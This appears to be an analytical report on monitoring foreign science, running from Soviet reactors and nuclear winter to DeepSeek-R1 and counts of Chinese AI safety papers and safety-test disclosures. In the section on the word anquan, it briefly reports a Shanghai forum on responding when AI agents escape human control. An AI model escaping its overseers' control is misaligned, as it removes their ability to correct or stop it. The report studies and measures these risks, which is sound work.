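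The danger of a disturbance to the reaction depends on its size relative to β, the small share of neutrons that fission releases late, which is roughly half of one per cent. If a disturbance adds less than β to the reaction, the power rises slowly enough for operators or machinery to respond, but a larger one can multiply the power within a second. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1992 review of the Chernobyl accident, losing all the water from the core could have added four to five times β.

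British nuclear engineers studied the RBMK in the mid-1970s and identified this weakness. They also noted that the reactor lacked the strong containment building that Western regulators required. The VVER lacked one too, so the Finns added a containment building of Western design to the two they bought for their power station at Loviisa, where the first started up in 1977. Anyone in the industry could see from this that Soviet safety standards differed from Western ones.

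Foreigners knew much less about what happened inside the plants. In 1975 fuel overheated and a channel burst in the first Leningrad reactor, and in 1982 the same kind of accident damaged the first reactor at Chernobyl. The Soviet authorities hid both from the public and did not properly inform the staff of other stations. In 1983 engineers starting up an RBMK in Lithuania found that the control rods could briefly increase the reaction when they entered the core, because their graphite lower sections displaced water. The designers told the other stations that they would limit how far operators could withdraw the rods, but did not do so. On 26 April 1986 the operators at Chernobyl's fourth reactor had withdrawn nearly all the rods when they pressed the emergency shutdown button.

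Soviet officials were still reassuring foreigners that February. In Soviet Life, a magazine for American readers, Ukraine's minister of power put the odds of a meltdown at one in 10,000 years. By then, Soviet RBMK reactors had run for fewer than 100 reactor-years in total, and accidents had damaged the fuel in at least two of the reactors. Neither accident was a full meltdown, so they do not strictly refute the minister. But few foreigners knew of them, and those who did would hardly have believed him.

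Soviet sources contained some partial warnings about the RBMK and Chernobyl. In 1979 Nikolai Dollezhal, the RBMK's chief designer, co-wrote an article in the Party journal Kommunist that recommended putting future nuclear plants in remote areas. He worried about land, water and waste, and did not say that his reactor was unsafe. In a secret report that year, the KGB told the Party leadership about poor construction work at Chernobyl. In March 1986 a Ukrainian literary newspaper published an article by Lyubov Kovalevska on missing and defective materials at the site, where a fifth reactor was under construction. Western readers could have bought that newspaper, but few people who followed reactor safety read Ukrainian literary weeklies. No Western government seems to have publicly warned about the RBMK.

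Western specialists knew that the RBMK was dangerous in certain conditions, but not how often Soviet operators came near those conditions. Soviet researchers knew more but could not get the plants to act on it. As with Biopreparat, published work showed what people knew how to do but revealed little about what their organisations were doing. Accident reports would have been the best evidence about practice, but the state hid them even from its own operators. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists impressed Western experts with a frank account of the Chernobyl disaster that put most of the blame on the operators. Western experts later had to revise their view, and the 1992 review shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design.

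### Borrowed smoke

Nuclear winter is the cooling that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities and forests blocked the sunlight. Paul Crutzen and John Birks raised the possibility in 1982, and in 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated how cold it might get. That year Soviet scientists announced that they had independently found the same thing.

Leon Goure, a specialist on Soviet military policy, examined this claim for the US Defense Nuclear Agency in *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (1985). He used published sources and conversations with Soviet scientists at a conference in Sicily. The leading Soviet model came from Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov at the Academy of Sciences' Computing Centre in Moscow. Aleksandrov told Goure that his team had about 20 mathematicians and computer scientists "and not a single meteorologist".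 They had adapted a 1971 American model of the atmosphere and took their figures for the war, the fires and the smoke from the American and European studies.

Agreement between two models that share the same inputs is weak confirmation. If Sagan's team had assumed three times too much smoke, Aleksandrov's results would have contained the same error. The American model was one-dimensional, treating the atmosphere as a single column of air, while Aleksandrov's covered the globe and let the ocean's temperature change. His model could therefore test whether the cooling would persist once winds and oceans were included. The test was rough, because the model divided the atmosphere into two layers and the Earth's surface into blocks of 12 by 15 degrees.

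It also contained a serious error, which Goure (1986), in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*, explains. Smoke absorbs some light and scatters the rest, and much of the scattered light still reaches the ground. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov treated all of it as absorbed. For sunlight from directly overhead, the share that gets through an absorbing layer is

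e<sup>−τ</sup>

where τ is the optical depth, a measure of how much the layer absorbs. The team used a value of 7, which lets through about 0.1% of the light. The corrected value, 2.2, lets through 11%. Michael MacCracken, an American climate scientist, calculated that the mistake was equivalent to putting about a billion tonnes of smoke into the air, when Sagan's team had assumed 225 million.

Goure found other reasons for suspicion. Aleksandrov had modelled a 10,000-megaton war, twice the size of the American team's main case, and explained that he had taken the figure from an early draft of their study. Sagan asked Soviet scientists for data on smoke from large fires, on dust from nuclear tests and on the kinds of war they thought likely, but they sent nothing. Soviet journals published no criticism of the nuclear winter theory. Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist who later showed Americans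 the lasers at Sary Shagan, led a committee of scientists that campaigned against American weapons programmes. When Goure asked him why the Soviets provided no data, he replied, "we use your data, we just interpret it our way."

Goure concluded that the Soviet work was derivative and that its main purpose was propaganda, though in 1986 he credited Aleksandrov and Stenchikov with the first attempt at a three-dimensional simulation. He was right that the work was derivative, and the claim that it provided independent confirmation was misleading. But borrowing a model does not show bad faith. Climate scientists routinely build on one another's models, and Aleksandrov's computer, a BESM-6, had less memory than an IBM personal computer.

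American intelligence agencies were more careful about motives. *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a joint assessment by the CIA and other agencies, drew mostly on what foreign scientists and diplomats had learned, and on interviews with a Soviet scientist who had recently defected. The agencies thought they understood the research fairly well but said they did not know what Soviet leaders privately believed. The defector was not Aleksandrov, who disappeared in Madrid in March 1985 and whose fate is still unknown.

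### Did the KGB invent it?

Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, told the American journalist Pete Earley that the KGB had invented nuclear winter to stop the United States from putting new missiles in Europe. In Earley's 2008 book, Tretyakov says the KGB used a false Soviet report on the climate effects of nuclear war and spread its message to peace groups and to Ambio, the Swedish journal that published Crutzen and Birks's paper.

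Tretyakov's story conflicts with Goure's findings, although people who distrust the Soviet research sometimes cite both. Goure traced the scenarios, the smoke figures and even the atmospheric model from the West to Moscow. If the KGB had invented the theory, at least some of the important numbers should have gone from Moscow to the West. Crutzen and Birks also published their reasoning, so other scientists could check it whatever their motives. American researchers ran their own simulations and found cooling, though later simulations showed less cooling than the first. The KGB may well have spread the theory even if it didn't invent it.

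### Sincere scientists and a government with a use for them

A government can exploit research that its scientists honestly believe. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten Soviet scientists study nuclear winter, and three expect a catastrophe while seven expect a mild effect. If officials let only the three travel and publish, every Soviet speaker at a foreign conference will be sincere, but the audience will still get a false impression of Soviet opinion. Questioning the speakers' honesty will not reveal the bias, because it comes from the officials' choice of speakers. A similar problem arises with Chinese statements on AI safety.

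Much of Goure's evidence concerns these officials. The absence of published criticism shows what censors allowed, and the leadership's continued building of missiles and shelters shows what it wanted. In 1984 a Soviet military journal told civil defence instructors that knowing about modern weapons "must not morally disarm our people". These facts support the charge of exploitation but are weak evidence about Aleksandrov.

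The missing data is not much better as evidence of insincerity. Goure himself noted that the state kept its war plans secret, so scientists could not use them in public. Cynical and honest scientists alike would have failed to answer Sagan on that point, so by Zlotnick's rule their silence is not evidence either way. The missing fire data is a little more suspicious. The Soviet press had reported enormous forest fires in the 1970s, and there was little military reason to keep data on their smoke secret, though perhaps nobody had measured it.

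Goure's second study contains some evidence that Stenchikov was not simply a propagandist. In 1985 he and an East German colleague, Peter Carl, corrected the error in the model and published the milder result in English. Other Soviet writers on nuclear winter ignored it and went on using the 1983 figures. Correcting the model would have been a strange way to frighten Western readers. The correction came late, after repeated Western criticism, so Stenchikov may have been protecting his reputation. Still, he published a number that weakened the official message, and the people responsible for that message left it out, as one would expect if he was a sincere scientist whose government was exploiting him.

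Goure reports that the Computing Centre had developed its climate model in the 1970s to study global warming and the biosphere, before nuclear winter had any propaganda value. The historian Eglė Rindzevičiūtė, who interviewed scientists from the centre for *The Power of Systems* (2016), treats their nuclear winter studies as a serious part of that longer programme. Scientists have reasons to remember their own motives kindly, so the interviews alone would not settle whether the work was serious. But Stenchikov continued to study the subject after the Soviet Union had collapsed and could no longer reward him for it. In 2007, by then working in the United States, he and the American climate scientists Alan Robock and Luke Oman published new simulations using a modern model, which again showed severe cooling after a large nuclear war. Robock was one of the scientists whom Goure had thanked in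 1986 for supplying Soviet papers.

The 1983 model overstated the absorption of sunlight by a factor of three, although the team that built it was honest. A team trying to mislead its readers could still have got the figure right. MacCracken found the size of the error by examining the physics, without having to judge the team's motives.

Washington also used the theory politically. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger 1985), a report to Congress by the American defence secretary, included the modernisation of American nuclear forces and President Reagan's missile defence programme among the policy implications. This is not evidence that Sagan, who opposed missile defence, had done his calculations for the Pentagon.

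The hardest question is whether Soviet leaders believed the warnings. In June 1985, Goure found no sign that nuclear winter had affected Soviet weapons policy, but his evidence came mostly from the two years before Mikhail Gorbachev took power that March. In an interview in 2000, Gorbachev said that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act against the arms race. A retired politician's memory is weak evidence, and Gorbachev also had an economic reason to act, because the Soviet Union could not afford the weapons. Records of what his advisers told him about the models at the time would be much better evidence than the scientists' public statements.

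## Monitoring after the Soviet collapse, 1991–2025

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Many of its scientists moved abroad or began publishing in English, and the US government worried much less about what the others were doing. China later became the rival whose science mattered most to American officials, but by then the government had ended public access to its translations of foreign publications.

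### The end of the public translations

By the end of the 1990s, the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), the CIA unit that monitored foreign radio, television and newspapers, had absorbed the JPRS, which had translated foreign articles for federal agencies since 1957. The JPRS's own reports stopped in the mid-1990s.

The public had been able to read FBIS translations since 1974. The Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Cuts Off Public Access to Its Translated News Reports* quotes a 1992 speech by J. Niles Riddel, the deputy director of FBIS, who said that intelligence officials strongly supported public access because they valued what outside scholars did with the material.

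Priorities changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026), FBIS became the CIA's Open Source Center in November 2005 (2004 according to the Federation of American Scientists) and concentrated on analysis for officials with security clearances. On 31 December 2013, the center cut off the feed to World News Connection, the Commerce Department's public subscription service. It became the Open Source Enterprise in 2016 and remains largely closed to outsiders.

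A CIA spokesman said the feed was technically outdated and would cost too much to update, though he gave no figure. He added that people could now find foreign material online and translate it by machine. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the translations were one of the few direct services intelligence agencies offered the public, and that scholars had cited them in many articles. It conceded that copyright limits had already made the service less useful.

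The point about machine translation was weak in 2013, when free online programs still garbled Chinese, but it is much stronger now. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, publishes official notices translated by Anthropic's model Claude and then edited by the newsletter. One example is a June 2026 notice from China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2026), on reporting breaches of mineral export controls. Morris replies that translation was only part of the job. Someone still has to find the obscure journal and know whether its author speaks for anyone important. The notice about Sputnik's frequencies in a Soviet radio magazine went unused because there was no such reader.

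### A system with 100,000 workers

China built a large monitoring system early and kept it. William Hannas, a former senior CIA officer, and Huey-Meei Chang describe it in a study published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The system is based on rules dating from 1958 and helped China develop nuclear and other strategic weapons. About 100,000 people work in it, in separate national and local organisations, and they have more than a dozen professional journals. China's top leaders personally follow the work and rely on it for national decisions.

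Hannas and Chang argue that American agencies undervalue open sources. They say American analysts use published material to support secret reporting, while Chinese analysts turn to it first. The Kyshtym explosion supports their argument, because the CIA held conflicting rumours about it that the Soviet ecology papers could have helped to sort out. The Soviet biological weapons programme counts against it, because published material would not have revealed Biopreparat.

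The two countries also need different things from foreign journals. A country that is behind can save years by copying published work, and CSET says China's system transfers foreign technology as well as tracking it. The leading country has less to copy and mainly wants to know what its rival will do next, so it could reasonably employ fewer people.

The figure of 100,000 is also hard to compare with American figures. Chinese uses one word, *qingbao*, for both "intelligence" and "information", and Hannas and Chang note that Chinese officials do not naturally separate the two. Some of the 100,000 workers may do what Americans would call library or patent research. A comparable American count would have to include science librarians and the staff of commercial databases.

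*China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) makes a claim that is harder to accept, that the system's budget was until recently larger than the state's spending on research and development. In 2015 the Chinese state spent roughly 300 billion yuan on research. A budget of that size, divided among 100,000 people, would be 3 million yuan each, or nearly half a million dollars. Either the budget covers much more than reading, perhaps including the purchase of foreign technology, or the comparison is wrong.

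### The 2022 plan for a watch on general AI

The 2022 report was written mainly to propose a permanent watch on Chinese work towards general AI, which it defined as software that can deal with unfamiliar situations on its own, whether or not it thinks like a person. In 2017 the Chinese government had announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

Hannas and colleagues wanted early warning of Chinese advances, but they also wanted to keep Americans from exaggerating the threat. They feared that Americans would take Chinese proclamations at face value and back a crash programme, as had happened with the supposed missile gap. They also hoped to spot dangerous work, since China was unlikely to admit safety inspectors, and to find subjects the two countries could cooperate on.

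The watch would start with a database of Chinese researchers, institutions and the links between them. Software would regularly search this database, several collections of scholarly papers, the internet and news feeds for 100 to 200 terms in English and Chinese. People who read Chinese would examine the results and write warnings. The report estimates that a useful version would need about eleven staff.

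Its first aim was to establish who was taking which steps, using two lists of signs, and it would not try to give China a score. The signs include bigger budgets, concentrations of computing power, recruitment of foreign specialists, and increased breeding of monkeys for research. Another is the disappearance of prominent researchers or lines of research, the clue that Flerov noticed in 1942.

AI safety research is on both lists, which makes sense because people who expect to build a powerful system have a reason to work on controlling it. But a company might also do more safety research because a regulator demanded it or a product had gone wrong. An official who received the alert without an explanation could mistake better precautions for a growing threat.

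A more basic problem was that the list of search terms included mind uploading, cyborgs and brain transplants but not large language models, the technology behind nearly all the main advances since. The omission came four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, even though the report described several Chinese large language models elsewhere.

Some entries were mistakes. "Relative strength index" is a tool for timing share purchases, and was probably included because it has the same initials as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself. The Chinese term listed for "architecture search", a way of designing neural networks automatically, refers to the architecture of buildings. The authors called the lists a first attempt and asked experts to help improve them. It is hard to list the important subjects before anyone knows what they are, a problem a CIA screener in 1956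 would have recognised.

### Xiamen and Wuhan

Hannas and colleagues tested their approach on two places. They counted Xiamen University as a success. Seth Baum, an American researcher, had dropped the university from his survey of artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects after its programme ended. In 2021 Hannas's team found a new AI institute there with many permanent posts, 93 papers co-written with the company Tencent, and a professor who called one unsolved problem the "key to AGI".

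They admitted that they had found no active AGI programme, but thought this was "likely a distinction without a difference". The difference is considerable, because any large university with an ordinary AI institute would have joint papers with technology companies and a few professors who talked about AGI. By Zlotnick's rule, such evidence should hardly change anyone's mind.

They considered Wuhan a failure of their monitoring. In mid-2021 they ranked Chinese organisations by the number of AI papers in Chinese journals and were surprised to find Wuhan University's School of Information Management second, with 1,249 papers in 2020. Looking back, they realised they had dismissed as an outlier a $10.2 million grant to one scientist in the city, nearly 90 times the average for such projects. They had also not noticed when a large AI computing centre opened there in May 2021.

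They may have been too hard on themselves. The School of Information Management is best known for library and information science, so many of its papers probably applied AI to documents and databases. It had ranked first in 2015, so its high position was not new. China's leading AI researchers also tend to publish in English at international conferences, so a count of papers in Chinese journals misses much of their work. By 2026 the companies with China's best models were in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, and Wuhan had not become the centre that the authors feared they had overlooked.

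### Universities, volunteers and newsletters

No government agency set up the monitoring as proposed. Universities and small organisations did most of the public monitoring of Chinese sources. CSET translates Chinese policy documents. Stanford University's DigiChina project follows Chinese technology policy and helped produce *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chinese open-weight models. Jeffrey Ding started the ChinAI newsletter in 2018, while he was a graduate student at Oxford, to publish his translations of Chinese writing on AI, and volunteers helped him.

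Two newsletters concentrate on safety. The Safe AI Forum's *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* introduces a fortnightly digest of Chinese regulatory filings, technical standards, company releases and safety papers. The forum, an American charity that promotes international cooperation on extreme AI risks, says that people often discuss such cooperation with an incomplete or outdated picture of what the Chinese are doing. The other newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, ran seven items between the start of August and the end of October 2026. It is published by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that also counts Chinese safety papers.

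CIA screening once made Soviet science look more military than it was. These newsletters could make Chinese AI look more concerned with safety than it is, because their writers look for safety work. A reader can correct for this by checking how much else a company published in the same month. The newsletters also depend on donors and a few writers, whereas the JPRS had some 4,000 translators under contract.

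### DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou owned by the founder of a hedge fund, released R1. This open-weight model worked through problems step by step and came close to OpenAI's best public model on tests of mathematics and programming. On 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips.

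Very little of this had been secret. DeepSeek had been releasing models and detailed papers, in English, since late 2023. In February 2024 it published the training method that it later used for R1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, a program marks each one, and the training makes the better answers more likely. Each answer gets a score:

score = (its mark − the group's average mark) / the group's standard deviation

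Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. If right answers count as 1 and wrong ones as 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Measured in standard deviations from the average, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the training pushes the model strongly towards whatever the right answers had in common. DeepSeek's method saved computing power by removing the second large model that older methods needed to judge how well the first was doing.

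The cost figure that alarmed investors was also public. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, the model on which it built R1, and reported in a paper that the final training run had taken 2.8 million hours of chip time, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The company stated there that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many news stories in January 2025 treated it as the whole cost.

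Specialists had noticed DeepSeek before the full release of its R1 model. The company's cheap V2 model started a price war among Chinese AI companies in May 2024. In July its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese outlet that his problem was access to advanced chips, not money, and the American newsletter ChinaTalk published a translation in November. When V3 appeared, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, publicly marvelled at its small budget. Anyone could try a preview of R1 on DeepSeek's website two months before the full release.

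People were therefore surprised mainly because they had not been paying attention. The timing of the panic is good evidence for this, because share prices fell a week after R1 came out and a month after DeepSeek published the cost. Expectations also played a part. Meinhardt and colleagues describe two shocks to Chinese developers in late 2022, when the United States restricted exports of the most powerful chips and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Anyone who assumed the chip controls were working had a reason to discount good results from DeepSeek.

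Outsiders did not know how many chips DeepSeek had or how much it had spent in total, and they could not have known that its method would work so well at a larger scale. DeepSeek is also easier to pick out now than it was in 2024, when at least half a dozen other Chinese companies were publishing strong models. As with Sputnik, a careful reader could have known that such an advance was possible, but not when it would happen.

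The monitoring proposed in 2022 might have detected DeepSeek. The company was too new to be in the original database, and the search terms left out language models, but they included AGI, which DeepSeek named as its goal from the start. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek had also talked openly about buying some 10,000 advanced chips, and concentrated computing power was one of the signs to be monitored.

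DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese AI easier to follow, at least for a time. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that the attention DeepSeek received showed other Chinese start-ups that an open release could help them attract investors and staff.

### What China has closed

Other sources had begun to close before R1. In the spring of 2023 CNKI, China's main database of academic journals, cut off foreign universities from some of its collections, including dissertations and conference papers. The 2022 plan had relied on CNKI. Wind, a financial data company, stopped giving some foreign customers information about Chinese companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank studies based on open Chinese data had helped to prompt the restrictions.

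Access to military sources has shrunk the most. Morris reports that the journal *China Military Science* no longer appears to be publicly available, and that the armed forces withdrew their navy and air force newspapers from foreign readers several years ago. In February 2025 China's internet regulator announced new limits on sharing military information online.

Morris fears that analysts will fill gaps in their knowledge by mirror-imaging, or assuming that others think as they do. In war games, he has watched American colleagues playing China attack civilians or launch nuclear weapons early, although Chinese military texts and past behaviour do not support either choice. This looks more like threat inflation than mirror-imaging, since few Americans would expect their own side to begin that way. But the main texts he relies on date from 2006 and 2013, so they are not conclusive evidence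 of what China would do today.

AI research remained much more open, but in October 2026 China proposed export controls that could affect it. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement by the commerce and science ministries, covers 23 AI technologies but exempts anything already public through open-source release or academic papers. In MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesman added that companies wanting to release AI technology as open source would get licences automatically. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps.

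The exemption protects papers already published. Neither the announcement nor the spokesman's answers say whether publishing a first paper on a listed technique would count as an export. Until the final rules take effect, companies must register certain transfers, such as selling or licensing a technology abroad. MOFCOM's list of these transfers does not include publishing a paper, though the ministry may add to it, so the immediate effect on ordinary research is likely to be small.

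Safety researchers may have more reason than most to worry about the draft. It would ban exports of technology for using AI to generate malicious code and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software vulnerabilities. A team that tests whether a model could help criminals has to work on both. A cautious Chinese laboratory might publish its test scores but withhold the method, which foreign readers need to judge the test.

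Foreign observers mostly doubt that the controls will end open releases. Concordia AI said the controls were "not the end of open weight". A Straits Times columnist thought Beijing was showing that it could stop the outflow, without yet doing so (*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, 2026). But AsiaOne mentions talks between officials and companies about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says China may treat models differently according to their risk. If companies kept their strongest models at home, the models foreigners could download would no longer be typical, and tests of them would understate what Chinese companies could do.

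### Proposals for a public service

Several Americans want the government to translate for the public again. Joaquin Castro, a congressman from Texas, has proposed a public translation centre. CSET recommends a National S&T Analysis Center within the government, mainly to protect the United States from technical surprise. In July 2026 Morris suggested that Congress move the Open Source Enterprise from the CIA to the Library of Congress, which would run a National Foreign Information Repository. At the time, the CIA's translations were still closed to the public, and his plan needed a new law.

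Morris expects the CIA to resist, and admits that money and copyright problems helped to end the old service. He suggests that the library could deal with copyright by publishing summaries and excerpts, but his answer on funding is weaker. He complains that journalists and independent researchers cannot afford commercial databases, yet his plan would admit only approved universities, charities and established think tanks. A student starting a newsletter, as Ding did, might not qualify on his own.

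Such a centre would have done little to prevent the shock over DeepSeek, whose papers were already in English, though it might have brought Liang's interview to American readers some months earlier. It would be more useful for Chinese technical standards, ministry notices and officials' speeches, most of which never appear in English.

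## Measuring Chinese AI safety research in 2025 and 2026

Chinese researchers publish much of their AI safety work in English on public websites, so translation matters less than it did for Soviet journals. Outsiders can count these papers and the safety tests that Chinese companies publish, and they can run many of the companies' models themselves. The resulting figures are more exact than most of what Cold War analysts had, but each measures something narrower than its title suggests.

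### Counting papers

Concordia AI publishes the main count of Chinese papers on the safety of frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Its 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, found nearly 15 such papers a month over the six months to spring 2024, up from an average of six a month over the previous seven months. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites Concordia's July 2026 report as counting about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026.

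The count therefore grew by roughly 90% a year up to June 2025 and 75% a year after that. The apparent slowdown means little, because the last two figures are for single months. If papers appear at random, a month with an expected count of 36 could easily have 30 or 42, and counts also rise when researchers hurry to finish papers before conference deadlines. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* puts the rise since 2023 at more than tenfold, starting from "a couple of papers a month". The rise is nine- or tenfold when measured from Concordia's 2024 figure of six a month.

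In the 2024 edition, Concordia's staff counted preprints and papers with substantial contributions from Chinese authors, but only if the research was on large models or on AI models for science. They knowingly left out many safety papers on smaller models because they wanted a list they could be confident about. This rule is sensible for a single year but can distort a trend. For example, Chinese researchers might write 100 safety papers every month, with 10 using large models in 2023 and 50 using them by 2026 because the models had become cheap and easy to download. Under the same rule, Concordia's count would rise fivefold without any increase in safety research.

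The rule also affects which subjects look weak. Concordia found little Chinese work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. It said this was partly because much interpretability research uses smaller models, which the count leaves out. A reader who saw only the chart could easily conclude that Chinese researchers were neglecting the subject.

Some of the growth reflects the growth of AI research overall. BestHub's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* reports that AI-related scientific papers rose 26% worldwide in 2025, to about 80,000. That rate would produce a 21% rise over ten months, while Concordia's count rose 58% between June 2025 and April 2026. This leaves a rise of about 31% (1.58 / 1.21) from other causes, including more interest in safety, the move to large models and more thorough searching. The comparison is rough because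 the 26% seems to cover papers that use AI in other fields as well as papers about AI.

Concordia also counts research groups, and found 13 in October 2023, 11 in May 2024 and 28 in July 2026. The count fell in 2024, even though the number of papers was rising fast, because Concordia adopted a stricter rule. A group now had to include someone who had been among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three frontier safety papers. Under a rule like this, more groups will qualify as the number of papers grows, so the later rise to 28 adds little information beyond the paper count.

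"Chinese" also needs a careful definition. The 2024 list includes Microsoft Research Asia, part of an American company, and a team at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, whose safety researchers were in the United States. A government that wants to know what skills exist inside China would count Microsoft's Beijing staff but not the ByteDance team, while one that wants to know what Chinese companies could use would do the opposite.

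None of these figures measures quality. Concordia tried to judge it from the senior researchers' records and found that 8 of the 11 groups had someone with a major conference award or nomination, or a place among the most-cited 2% of scientists in their field. It called these measures incomplete and lagging. The citation data stopped at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, so they mostly reflect work on other subjects. The measures show that able people had moved into safety research, but not that their safety papers were good. A panel of working scientists like FASAC's would be slower but would judge the papers' quality better.

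In the 2026 figures, 20 of the 28 groups are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, co-authored about a tenth of the papers. The companies that build most of China's leading models are therefore a small part of the count. They may do safety research without publishing it, or do very little, and the number of papers would be the same in either case.

### Other countries, and a single source

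Whether 57 papers a month is a lot depends on what other countries produce. CSET compared countries by using the same software to sort papers published from 2017 to 2022. About 40% of the safety papers had American authors and about 12% had Chinese ones. China now leads the world in AI publications overall, according to AI News's summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. Chinese researchers therefore seem to have written less about safety than the size of their field would suggest, at least before ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have counted recent American papers by Concordia's rules, so its figures cannot show whether China is catching up.

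Much of what foreigners know about Chinese AI safety research comes through Concordia, which counts the papers, tests the models and publishes a newsletter that many outsiders read. Kwan Yee Ng, a member of its staff, describes it as a social enterprise in the talk *AI Policy in China* and is a named contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Concordia wrote a framework for managing AI risks with Shanghai AI Lab, whose papers it also counts.

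Concordia wants China to take AI safety seriously, which gives it a reason to report that China is doing so, and its office in Beijing means it has to stay on reasonable terms with the authorities. There is no sign that it has distorted its figures. It has published unwelcome results about Chinese models, and it put its list of papers and its selection rules online, so anyone can look up a paper and disagree with how it was classified. Readers of the CIA's counts of cybernetics institutes could not do that. The remaining risk is an unintentional bias that nobody else is in a position to notice. A second team could check for one at little expense by sorting a few hundred of the same papers without seeing Concordia's decisions.

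### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and a writer may well intend both meanings at once. By contrast, a human translator can usually tell from context whether a Russian word means "cell" or "cage".

In English, AI safety means protecting people from harm an AI system might cause, and AI security means protecting the system from attack. Concordia limited its 2024 report to safety, and translated the Chinese term as "safety/security" where its meaning was unclear. The report excluded model theft, data protection and the guarding of computing sites, but included two subjects that belong to both fields: the misuse of models for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, and attacks that trick a model into misbehaving.

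Two news reports from July 2026 give an idea of the range of work called AI safety in China. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, describes a state-led set of tests for data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Six days later, *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (新浪科技, 2026), from the Chinese company Sina's technology site, used the word *anquan* ("safety" or "security") in its headline about a Shanghai forum. One of the forum's main subjects was how to respond when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escape human control.

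Counts published as "Chinese AI safety papers" can differ enormously depending on which meaning of *anquan* they use. Suppose 1,000 Chinese papers in a year have "AI *anquan*" among their keywords. Of these, 500 are about protecting data, 300 about banned content, 120 about resisting attacks on models and 80 about dangerous abilities or loss of control. A keyword search would count all 1,000. A reader using something like Concordia's definition would count 200, and one who cared only about catastrophes would count 80.

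In Chinese AI policy and research, *anquan* covers technical safety as well as political control, though some Western readers assume it is only a polite word for censorship. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that a Chinese safety framework lists "challenges to existing social order" among its risks. He concludes that China's system of AI rules "is not about safety in the Western sense". Political control is a large part of it, but the evidence shows other concerns too. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-backed testing institution had greatly expanded its benchmark to include frontier risks. An earlier issue described a state-affiliated think tank's finding that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. An American safety researcher would recognise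 that as safety work, so analysts have to read each test or paper to tell which kind of *anquan* it is about.

### 31 results for 857 models

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story, reports the findings. SemiAnalysis found published safety results that it could match to the specific model for 31 models, or 3.6%. Only nine of these had such a result at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models, so the remaining 13 must have had some disclosure but no matching result.

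Chinese companies may have tested more than 3.6% of their models. The firm's researchers did not present that figure as the share tested, and noted that companies could have tested in private. How likely that is depends on how often companies publish the tests they run. Suppose companies tested 500 out of 1,000 models and published results for a tenth of those, or 50. Of the 950 models without a published result, 450 would have been tested, so a model with no published result would still have a 47% chance of having been tested.

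In general, if *t* is the share of models that companies tested and *f* is the share with a published result,

chance that an unpublished model was tested = (*t* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

SemiAnalysis measured *f*, which is 0.036. Nobody outside the companies knows *t*. The review's figure fits very different assumptions about it:

| Share of models tested | Share of tests published | Chance that a model with no published result was tested |
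|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 7% |
| 50% | 7% | 48% |
| 90% | 4% | 90% |

On testing, the review can show only that companies tested at least 3.6% of the models. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the company "does not appear" to have done any safety tests before releasing V3.2 in late 2025. The wording is careful, but a reader could easily take it to mean that DeepSeek did no safety tests.

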